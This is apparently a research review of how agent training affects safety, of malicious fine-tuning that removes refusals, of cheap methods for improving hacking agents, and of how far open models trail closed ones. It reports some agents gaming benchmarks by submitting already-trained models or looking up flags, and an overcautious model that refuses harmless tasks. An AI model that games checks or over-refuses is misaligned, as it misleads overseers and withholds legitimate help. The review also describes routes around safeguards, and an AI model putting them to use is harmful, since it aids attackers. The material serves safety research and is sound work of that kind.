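Cho and colleagues tested models trained without tools on mathematics and programming, where success should have little to do with safety. On average, the share of harmful outputs was 3.2 percentage points lower after reinforcement learning and 24.8 points higher after training on demonstrations of reasoning. However, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-32B's harmful outputs from 9.9% to 15.7% on the largest of the five test sets, an increase well beyond the margin of error. Two models that started from the same Qwen model and learned from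 demonstrations reached 27.5% and 50.3%.

The search results suggest that rewarding a model for answering harmless questions also affects its responses to harmful ones. A real model uses the same weights for both, but the formula misses this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the change inside the models. They recorded internal activity as each search began and compared searches with harmful queries to those with harmless ones. The average difference gave them a direction in the model's internal states. Shifting the original Qwen model's activity along this direction raised the average safety of its queries from 36.1 to 64.5 out of 100.

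By the end of training, the agents' internal states lay about 2.5 times as far in the harmful direction as the original models' did. The original models already had this direction, so training apparently strengthened an existing tendency. In Qwen, it was almost unrelated to the direction that controls refusal, which helps explain how the searches could become less safe while refusals stayed the same.

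### A penalty that works with harmless data

To prevent the shift, Yang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward during training:

r = r_task − λ · max(0, h · d)

Here r_task is the reward for a correct answer, d is the harmful direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training program gets h, the internal state, by running the text up to the start of the search through an unchanged copy of the original model. The product h · d is positive when h points towards harmful searches.

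This method needs only harmless questions because some of them produce queries that fall slightly on the harmful side, 9.7% for Qwen and 13.6% for Llama. For those queries, h · d averaged about 0.04. With λ = 16, the penalty would be 0.64, so a correct answer would earn 0.36 instead of 1. The agent can avoid this loss by searching more cautiously.

Within 200 steps, the penalty restored the safety of the searches to the original models' level, with little loss of accuracy and 0.3% more computation. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect. Adding 8,000 harmful examples brought no further improvement. When the researchers trained only on harmful examples, with no reward for correct answers, the agent stopped searching or produced meaningless placeholder queries.

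Even the original Qwen and Llama models scored low in the tests of internal directions, averaging 36.1 and 27.6 out of 100 for the safety of their queries before any adjustment. The researchers measured the repair with the same trigger that had revealed the problem, so it is unclear how well the repair would work against other ways of leading the agent to search.

### Safety on ToolEmu

Plaut studied agents that cause harm through carelessness while carrying out mostly legitimate requests. The experiments used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools, so mistakes do no real damage. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing medical order. An evaluator model scored this response 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 out of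 3 for safety. After safety training, the agent asked the user for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

Refusing would often be the wrong response on this benchmark. For example, one user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing could be one of the most dangerous things the agent could do.

Plaut trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training. For a better response (y₊) and a worse one (y₋) to the same task, DPO reduces

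−log σ(β · [log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the model at the start of that stage, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. A lower β lets the model move further from its starting point.

To build the pairs, Plaut ran 27 models on all the tasks and had two evaluator models score the resulting 3,888 trajectories. One set of pairs favoured safety, another helpfulness, and a third the average of the two. Plaut trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half. The evaluator whose scores guided the training did not judge the result, so an agent could not do well just by learning that evaluator's quirks.

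All 19 open-weight models in Plaut's study scored poorly on safety, usually because they acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut had expected helpfulness training to destroy the safety that developers had given the models, but the models had little to begin with. Plaut therefore trained the four models first for safety and then for helpfulness.

### How much safety persisted

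The persistence measure compares three versions of a model:

persistence = (Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)) / (Safety(S) − Safety(H))

S stands for safety training alone, H for helpfulness training alone, and S,H for safety training followed by helpfulness training. Suppose a hypothetical model scores 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.0 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.2 after both. Persistence is (2.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0), or 80%. If the model had scored 1.0 after both, persistence would be zero.

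In the real experiments, persistence averaged 84% at both settings of β that Plaut tried. Individual results ranged from 64% for Mistral NeMo to 105% for Qwen, whose safety rose slightly during helpfulness training, probably by chance. But when safety training came second, only 11% of the gain in helpfulness persisted at one setting and 4% at the other.

Persistence does not measure whether an agent is safer than it was before any of this training. If the invented model had started with a safety score of 1.5 and ended with 1.5 after both stages, its persistence would be 33%, even though it had become no safer overall. Plaut compared against the helpfulness-only model because the original score reflects the developer's earlier choices.

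High persistence could also result from either durable safety training or weak helpfulness training. DPO keeps a model near its starting point, but Plaut notes that the safety stage still produced a large change under the same settings. The models may also have already been so quick to act that helpfulness training could change little. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but has not ruled it out.

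The lasting safety also came with a loss of helpfulness. Across all the training runs, models that gained more in safety tended to lose more in helpfulness, and a straight line accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Models trained on both goals at once fell on the same line.

The tasks don't force this trade-off between helpfulness and safety. One of the evaluators gave the closed model GPT-5.1 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, and gave Phi-4 2.69 and 1.74. An agent can often do well on both by looking up the missing information before it acts. Plaut's training data included such behaviour, but the trained models did not learn it reliably, perhaps partly because far fewer pairs were available for training on both goals together.

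### How both results can hold

| | Yang and colleagues | Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | Searching for harmful information | Acting carelessly, mostly on legitimate requests |
| Training method | Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers | Preference training on pairs of trajectories |
| Safety before the final training | Refusals learned from the developer | Careful tool use learned just beforehand |
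| Test conditions | Ordinary use, and being led to search before refusing | Ordinary use |

An agent could pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, it might check a patient's records before changing a prescription but still write a harmful query when led to search. Training for helpfulness on ToolEmu also encourages some caution, since a wrong dose or a deleted file can spoil the task. Rewarding a search agent for correct answers does not similarly encourage it to rephrase a harmful request.

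Preference training does not reliably preserve safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested published versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training, using ordinary chat tests without tools. Preference training with DPO increased the share of unsafe answers in both the standard version and the version trained to reason at length. Later reinforcement learning reduced that share on one of the two benchmarks. On the other, AILuminate, the standard version gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% at the end of its training.

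The behaviour being rewarded also seems to affect safety. Latif and colleagues tested OLMo models that had gone through reinforcement learning without the usual instruction training first. On the SORRY-Bench safety test, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of prompts, compared with 10.3% for a model rewarded for following instructions and 55.7% for one trained on general tasks. The training data also differed, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. *Bait* (2026) reports that training with a deliberately harmful reward destroys safety more thoroughly than training on harmful demonstrations.

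Starting models can differ in ways that a refusal test doesn't reveal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained on safety material late in pretraining and one trained on ordinary web text. After supervised fine-tuning, the version with safety material refused slightly less overall. After both went through the same DPO stage, that version refused more, because its refusal rate had fallen less. Plaut's models had just had intensive training in careful tool use, so their safety may have been unusually hard to remove.

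### Training ability and safety together

Developers can also teach a model to complete tasks and act safely in the same training. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B this way to operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Their demonstrations included 2,199 successful runs of ordinary tasks and 81 refusals. Another 460 showed an agent avoiding a hazard, such as a fake website or a deceptive pop-up, and then finishing the user's task.

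After this supervised stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning on 961 ordinary tasks. The reward depended only on task completion, so this stage tested whether later ability training would erase the safety the agent had learned. The table's middle column shows the success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. The last column shows the share of attacks the agent avoided on OS-BLIND, where innocent-looking instructions can lead to harm.

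| Training | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.80% | 5.00% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.03% | 6.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.19% | 13.00% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.48% | 67.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.21% | 66.70% |
| All three kinds of demonstration | 49.72% | 66.30% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.17% | 64.30% |

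Later training to improve the agent's abilities erased very little of its safety. The share of ordinary tasks it completed rose by 4.45 percentage points, while the share of attacks it avoided fell by 2 points. This agrees with Plaut's result, although the training methods and tests were different. Longer training might do more damage, because the agent was not rewarded for continuing to refuse.

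The 81 refusals produced most of the gain in safety, even though they made up only 3% of the demonstrations. Adding more refusals did not improve safety further and made the agent worse at ordinary work, while examples of handling hazards helped it stay useful. Developers may therefore need only a few refusals to make an agent safer, provided they come from the agent's usual setting.

OS-BLIND also counts an attack as avoided when the agent fails by accident or refuses unnecessarily. Accidental failure probably does not explain most of the gain, since the trained agent was better at ordinary tasks than the original. Unnecessary refusals on OS-BLIND are harder to rule out.

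*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with preferences. The agent makes a plan, can pause to write out a safety check, and then either acts or calls a refusal tool. During training, it makes four attempts at each task. A judge model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one, and the reward for each attempt depends largely on how many comparisons it wins. Training can therefore favour refusing at once over stopping only after an unsafe action.

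The effects depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B became both safer and more useful. Its refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 74% to 87%, and its score on a benchmark of harmless tool use rose from 21.0 to 28.5. Phi-4 became more useful but somewhat less safe, as in Plaut's study. It had been overcautious, refusing 43% of harmless tasks, and training cut this to 19%. However, its refusal rate on harmful tasks also fell, from 94% to 88%, and it became easier to mislead with malicious instructions.

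With Qwen2.5-7B, comparing attempts in pairs worked better than scoring each one separately, which produced a refusal rate of only 79%. Without the written safety check, the rate was 59%. Agarwal and colleagues did not follow this with training for ability alone, so their results don't show how long the improvement would last.

Zhan and colleagues likewise trained for accuracy and safety at once, rewarding safe search queries as well as safe final answers. Their 7-billion-parameter agent gave harmful outputs to 0.2% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 36.3% for the agent trained on accuracy alone, and answered ordinary questions about equally well. The smaller agent still gave harmful outputs to 15.0% of requests. Blocking unsafe queries in the larger agent trained on accuracy alone lowered its rate only to 31.1%.

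In *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), training Qwen3.5-4B on safety demonstrations alone sharply reduced its usefulness. Adding reinforcement learning with feedback on safety recovered much of that loss and gave the highest refusal rate of the versions tested, 77.27% on AgentHarm. Further training may therefore reverse a loss of usefulness from an earlier stage of safety training, at least in a small model.

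### A comparison that would settle the question

Researchers would have to vary one factor at a time to find out why the results differ. They could take two copies of one recent open-weight model and give one copy extra training in safe tool use. They would then train each copy on the same harmless search tasks in separate runs, using demonstrations, preference pairs or reinforcement learning. They would stop each run at the same success rate on new harmless tasks, so that differences in safety could not come from one method having taught the agent more.

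Every agent would then face harmful requests in ordinary use, the same requests after it had been led to search first, and legitimate requests that call for care. The harmful requests would have to come at the same points in each agent's session, because a difference in timing could easily hide the effect of training. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B acted safely on 5.7% of harmful requests at the start of a session and 57.8% after 20 ordinary tasks.

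With three repetitions, this design needs 18 training runs. Plaut's runs took about 20 hours each on one graphics processor, so 18 runs of that length would take about 15 days, though reinforcement learning with live tools would probably take longer.

If reinforcement learning were the only method that made the searches less safe, the training method would explain most of the disagreement. If the copy with extra safety training stayed safe under all three methods, the starting model would matter more than the training method. If the same agent became less safe in its searches but stayed careful with legitimate requests, the two studies would have measured different things.

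A second set of runs should replace the search tasks with bug fixes. Yang and colleagues tested only search, so their results don't show whether agents that run code suffer the same damage. Copying a user's wording does little to help repair a program, so if rewarding close copying causes the damage, reinforcement learning on bug fixes should do much less harm.

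## What deliberate modification can achieve

Someone who wants a harmful agent can remove a model's refusals, train it in new harmful skills, or do both. Removing refusals takes few resources. Adding skills takes more, and the results depend heavily on the subject and on how thoroughly the original developer trained the model.

### Removing refusals

Training a model further or editing its weights directly can remove most of its trained refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, reports that retraining at that price left a model of this size refusing only about 1% of requests.

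Hadley's organisation also asked 27 models for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Two of the models, altered copies that third parties had published on mainstream sites, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Each test was a single written question without tools, so the study measured willingness to answer more than ability to carry out a plan.

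Deliberate modification can remove a model's refusals while preserving its skills. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss-120b with a refusal rate near 0% that kept its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Removing refusals may damage the largest models more. Hadley says that the outcome at that scale is uncertain and that performance often declines, although someone has carried out a targeted removal on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

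How much an attacker gains from removing a model's refusals depends on how often the model refused before. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it would not answer them, but it never refused in OpenAI's hacking tests. Removing its refusals therefore mattered a great deal for biology and very little for hacking. The same may be true of Kimi K3 for hacking, since its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in a government test reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

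Many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, so the main concern is determined misusers. The report also warns that people may be able to study an open model without a provider monitoring them and find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

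That budget was generous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on H100 graphics processors. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) assumes a rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour, at which the run would cost about $5 million to $6 million. The imagined attacker could therefore afford a large part of the computing used to train the model, though not OpenAI's staff or experience.

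The researchers removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train one version for biology and another for hacking. They asked whether either version would reach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also asked whether releasing the model would add much to what open models could already do.

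They compared the trained versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. For biology, they also compared them with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
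| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 points worse | Not tested |
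| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not tested |

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version had reached High, and the company released the model.

### Where the biology gains came from

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. The trained version did better than the human experts on the long-answer questions but worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite added training aimed at that weakness.

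Wallace and colleagues also had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and took the most common answer. This did not help, so an attacker could not have made up for the model's gaps in biology by running it repeatedly and taking a majority vote.

OpenAI had tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology by filtering the pretraining data and using about half as much of several biology datasets. To check the effect, the researchers removed the refusals of gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two then did about equally well in biology, so cutting the data had apparently made little difference.

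This result is partly reassuring, because if the missing data mattered so little, an attacker might gain little by restoring it. But Wallace and colleagues did not test this, and they list restoring the filtered documents as a change that could make the model more dangerous. Halving some datasets is also a mild intervention, so the result is weak evidence about filters that remove a subject almost entirely.

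### Why hacking barely improved

For the hacking version, Wallace and colleagues used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player must get past the security of a program or system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Training slightly raised the model's score on harder challenges it had not seen, but the change was within the margin of error.

The researchers also used five cyber ranges, four of them easy. No model completed any of them without hints. OpenAI's paper implies that some models succeeded with hints, while its model card says that none did.

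The gain was small for several reasons. The original model already attempted every hacking task, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser helped little because the trained agent didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from the agent's general weaknesses. It misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. The model had already had extensive agent training, and training on a few hundred hacking challenges did not fix these faults.

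Imitating a stronger model's successful attempts and choosing among several possible next steps added at most four percentage points. Retrying was more promising. To estimate how many attempts an attacker would need, the researchers fitted the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α measures how much each new attempt adds. If α = 1, the attempts are independent. If α = 0.5, then 16 attempts are worth only four independent ones. With p = 20%, that would give a 59% chance of success instead of 97%.

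The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional challenges at 367 attempts, but this was extrapolated from far fewer attempts, so the exact number means little. Wallace and colleagues think that a well-funded attacker could make hundreds of attempts on a private machine, for example when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden while targeting a live system.

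### What the comparison left out

OpenAI did not give the rival open models the malicious training it gave gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates how dangerous those models could become. The omission probably made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. If an attacker could have improved Kimi K2 just as much, releasing gpt-oss added even less danger than the test suggested, but open models as a whole were more dangerous than it suggested.

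For hacking, gpt-oss was compared only with o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered acceptable. The test could show that gpt-oss was no better at hacking than o3, but not whether it helped attackers more than existing open models did.

The baseline also changed during the biology tests. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1 as the main open model for comparison, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. By then SecureBio, the outside group that ran the four biology tests, had already finished and had found the trained gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI relied partly on the two newer models to conclude that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. Because small advances can add up, Wallace and colleagues recommend judging absolute risk as well.

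Outside experts from METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models) and SecureBio, along with the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations about the test after seeing a draft and some unpublished details. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. The changes included stronger scaffolds and more training on laboratory errors. But the final scaffolds were still simple, and the hacking data included no newly discovered flaws in real software.

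### How far newer models have moved on

The conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk applied to August 2025 and relied on models that are now old. In November 2025, Moonshot replaced Kimi K2 with Kimi K2 Thinking, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026.

The change is clearest in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open model, on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack by itself in one of ten attempts. In OpenAI's test a year earlier, neither gpt-oss nor o3 had finished even the easy cyber ranges unaided. The two tests used different ranges, so they don't give an exact rate of progress.

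"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than a real company network because nobody is defending it, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers made sure that a route through it existed. The agent also started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks under those conditions.

The test used the model as Moonshot hosted it, a few days before the planned release of the weights, so the result does not include anything an attacker could add by modifying it. Ordinary agent training also reduces the kinds of weaknesses that held gpt-oss back, such as poor use of time and tools. OpenAI's finding that malicious training barely helped is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a newer model is before anyone modifies it.

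### Five ways to improve a hacking agent

An attacker with far fewer resources than OpenAI can still improve an open model's performance. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined what someone could achieve with 8 hours on one H100 processor, for less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and did not let it learn from a stronger model or a human expert. The main test was 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, a benchmark based on a hacking competition for high school students.

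| Change to the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| More attempts at each task | More tasks solved, with smaller gains from each extra attempt |
| More steps in each attempt | Also helpful, until the agent repeated one command or ran out of room for text |
| Revised instructions after each failure | The largest gain within the budget |
| Training on the agent's own successes | Better results on new tasks, from only 33 successful runs |
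| A redesigned scaffold | Some gain, but with uneven results from one design to the next |

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the tasks on its first attempt. The best approach improved on this by more than 40%. If that is a relative increase, as the paper's wording suggests, the agent went from solving about 21 of the 36 tasks to at least 29.

Part of this gain arose because Wei and colleagues compared a single attempt by the original agent with several attempts by the improved one. With the same number of attempts, revising the instructions still beat simple retrying, but by less than the reported gain. The test also used only 36 tasks, and they were fairly easy.

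Only one of the five changes, training on the agent's successes, alters the weights. When the researchers trained the agent for longer, it did better on its first attempt at the practice tasks but produced less varied solutions, so it gained less from retrying. An attacker who can make many attempts may therefore prefer an agent with less of this training.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's. Wei and colleagues started with an older, weaker agent and gave it easier tasks, while gpt-oss had already had extensive agent training. OpenAI also found that more attempts could help. Expensive training can therefore produce a small improvement while cheaper changes to how the agent runs produce a large one.

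### Clear success signals and networks that cannot be reset

Hacking suits this sort of self-improvement because an agent can often tell at once whether it has succeeded. If it reads a file it should not have had access to, the attack worked. Wei and colleagues call such a check a strong verifier. It lets an attacker train the agent on its successes without an expert to judge each attempt. Stolen data or a reward for reporting a flaw can also be worth far more than the extra computing costs.

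Feedback is usually slower in biology. A model can propose a change to a laboratory procedure in seconds, but testing it may require materials, skilled people and a long wait. More computing cannot replace that experiment, although it can help with parts of the work that a program can check.

Other groups have gained more than OpenAI did from training on verified hacking attempts. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes CTF-Dojo, a project that trained agents on 486 successful attempts and raised scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), Li and colleagues, a team of seven, trained three open-weight models on 164,269 attempts and report average gains of 23.76% on CyberGym, a test based on flaws in real software, and 10.49% on capture-the-flag challenges. Most attackers could not easily assemble that much training data, but the project did not need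 a large company.

As with bug fixing, a clear signal can reward cheating. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out that the check confirms an agent found the flag but not how, so an agent that looks up a published solution earns the same credit as one that breaks the system's security. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites with solutions for this reason.

The greatest limit on self-improvement is that many real systems can't be reset. An attacker can study a program on a private computer, restore it after each failure and start again. But a live network may respond to an attack by locking an account after several wrong passwords or blocking the attacker's address, and its owner may notice. Wei and colleagues therefore count only first attempts when they estimate the danger to such systems.

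In that situation, an attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, for example on a copy of the target. This takes more computing, and the copy may leave out whatever makes the real network difficult to attack. The obstacle is much smaller when the attacker is looking for flaws in software that anyone can download, since all the failed attempts can happen in private. The attacker could do most of the work on a private copy and approach the live system only with an attack that already works.

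### Whether coding agents lower the skill required

So far, modifying a model well has taken some knowledge of machine learning, but coding agents may be making that knowledge less necessary. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black of the research organisation GovAI, describes an attempt to undo a safeguard in Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences whose developers had left certain virus data out of its training for safety. One of the three, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used the coding agent Claude Code to reverse this omission over a weekend for about $760. The agent did most of the technical work and never refused.

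The modification only partly worked. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next letter of a sequence. Guessing evenly among the four letters of DNA would give 4. Median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44 for viruses in the new training data. It also fell from 3.60 to 3.09 for viruses the model had not seen, but that change was not statistically significant. Other public models already do better, so Righetti and colleagues think the modified model adds little danger.

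The case is also weak evidence about complete beginners, because the engineer knew how to train AI models and Claude Code could use training software that another group had published. The experiment had no comparison with someone doing the same work without an agent. It does show that an agent could supply much of the biological knowledge that the engineer lacked.

Rank and colleagues tested more directly whether agents can train other models. They gave each agent a small base model, a benchmark to improve on and 10 hours with one H100 processor. Across seven harmless benchmarks, the models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% before training and 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. The agents' gains were modest, since the base models reached 18.1% when given a few worked examples in the prompt.

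The agents did much better on narrow goals. One trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of how well models call software tools, against 67% for Google's own version. This matters for misuse because an attacker may need a model to do only one thing well, while a developer has to produce a model that is good at many things.

The best result came from Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored only 9.9%, and GLM-5, the best open-weight agent in the comparison, reached 13.9%. *AutoTrainess* (2026), which later used the same benchmark, reports that smaller agents such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B still did poorly. This kind of help has therefore come mainly from strong models, but current agents are considerably more capable than those Rank and colleagues tested.

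Some agents in these tests cheated by submitting a model that someone else had already trained. People who only want a model without refusals can likewise download one that someone else has altered, so better coding agents make the biggest difference to people who need a model that nobody has published yet. Those people still have to judge whether the result works, which may take as much expertise as making it.

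### Which modifications matter most as models improve

Removing refusals should matter more as models become more capable, because a more capable model can complete more of the harmful tasks it would otherwise have refused. Suppose two hypothetical models both refuse 90% of harmful tasks. The weaker model completes 10% of the tasks it attempts, and the stronger completes 60%. Removing all refusals would raise the weaker model's attack success rate from 1% to 10%, and the stronger model's from 6% to 60%.

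Extra training probably adds less to a model that is already good at the task. If training raised a weaker model's success rate from 10% to 20% and a stronger model's from 60% to 65%, removing the stronger model's refusals would matter far more than the extra training. The small gain in OpenAI's hacking test fits this pattern, as do the shrinking gains from training newer models to fix bugs.

There are two exceptions. First, removing refusals achieves almost nothing if a model hardly ever refuses, as with gpt-oss and hacking. Better scaffolds and more attempts then become the main ways to increase the danger. Second, training can still add a lot of capability where the original developer left out important knowledge, or where an attacker has large amounts of specialist data and a reliable way to check success. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that hacking may be such a case even for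 recent models.

Researchers could test this by making four versions of each of three successive releases from one developer: the original, one without refusals, one with extra training in a harmful skill, and one with both changes. Each version would attempt the same new tasks with the same computing budget, first with a simple scaffold and then with a better one. They would keep adding attempts until the scores levelled off, as Wei and colleagues recommend. They would also modify and test the best rival open models in the same way, which OpenAI did not do.

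If removing refusals mattered more with each release and extra training mattered less, developers could learn most of what they need from a fairly cheap test of the model with its refusals removed. If extra training continued to add a lot, they would have to repeat something like OpenAI's expensive exercise for each major model. Tse and colleagues already call such worst-case testing a necessary step before release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for testing under malicious fine-tuning, but says it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

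A further comparison would measure how much coding agents help beginners modify models. People with no machine learning experience would try to give a model a harmless new skill, half with an agent and half without. The researchers would record how many succeeded, how long they took and whether they could tell if the model had improved. Repeating this with each generation of agents would show how quickly agents are reducing the expertise needed, without anyone having to build a dangerous model.

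## How far open-weight agents trail closed ones

An attacker who modifies an open-weight model starts with the abilities it had when its developer released it. Governments have measured hacking more carefully than other abilities, and the best open models of mid-2026 were about as good at it as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

This lag is the time defenders have to prepare. It also affects the marginal risk of a release, because an open model that is far behind gives attackers little they couldn't get by tricking a closed one.

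### Counting the lag in days

The usual method takes an open model's score and looks back to the first closed model that did as well:

lag = t_open − t_closed(s)

Here s is the open model's score, t_open is the day its weights became public, and t_closed(s) is the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least s. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this measure to an index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in early December 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

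By 3 December, the same model was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so a lag measured on release day is a low point. Small differences in score can also change the lag considerably. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, scored 323, only 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that put it level with Claude Fable 5 and 177 days behind.

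Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Defenders outside those companies can't use unreleased models, so the public lag is a better guide to how long they have to prepare than to how far ahead the companies are.

### The UK measurement

In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of how well open and closed models hack. The comparison used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Of these, 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years of experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

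GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models from four months earlier, at all four levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, from five months earlier. There were only eight expert tasks, so each accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the score at that level, and the match there is less precise than it sounds. But the open models also matched the same closed ones when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the token limit to 50 million.

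To test long attacks, AISI used "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network described earlier, with ten runs per model and 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

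GLM-5.2's progress suggests that long plans were at least part of the problem. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. In *Import AI 465*, Clark sees a broader pattern of open models doing well on short tests but generalising less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but AISI's results fit that pattern.

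AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It never published those tests in detail, and the old and new ranges overlap. But a November 2025 evaluation by CAISI, in the US, supports the older figure. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, solved 50.5% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws. Opus 4, released almost six months earlier, had solved 66.7%.

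### How the choice of test changes the gap

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different hacking tests from AISI's but reached almost the same result, placing GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. In overall ability, it placed the model level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Individual scores vary much more than these summaries suggest.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
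|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
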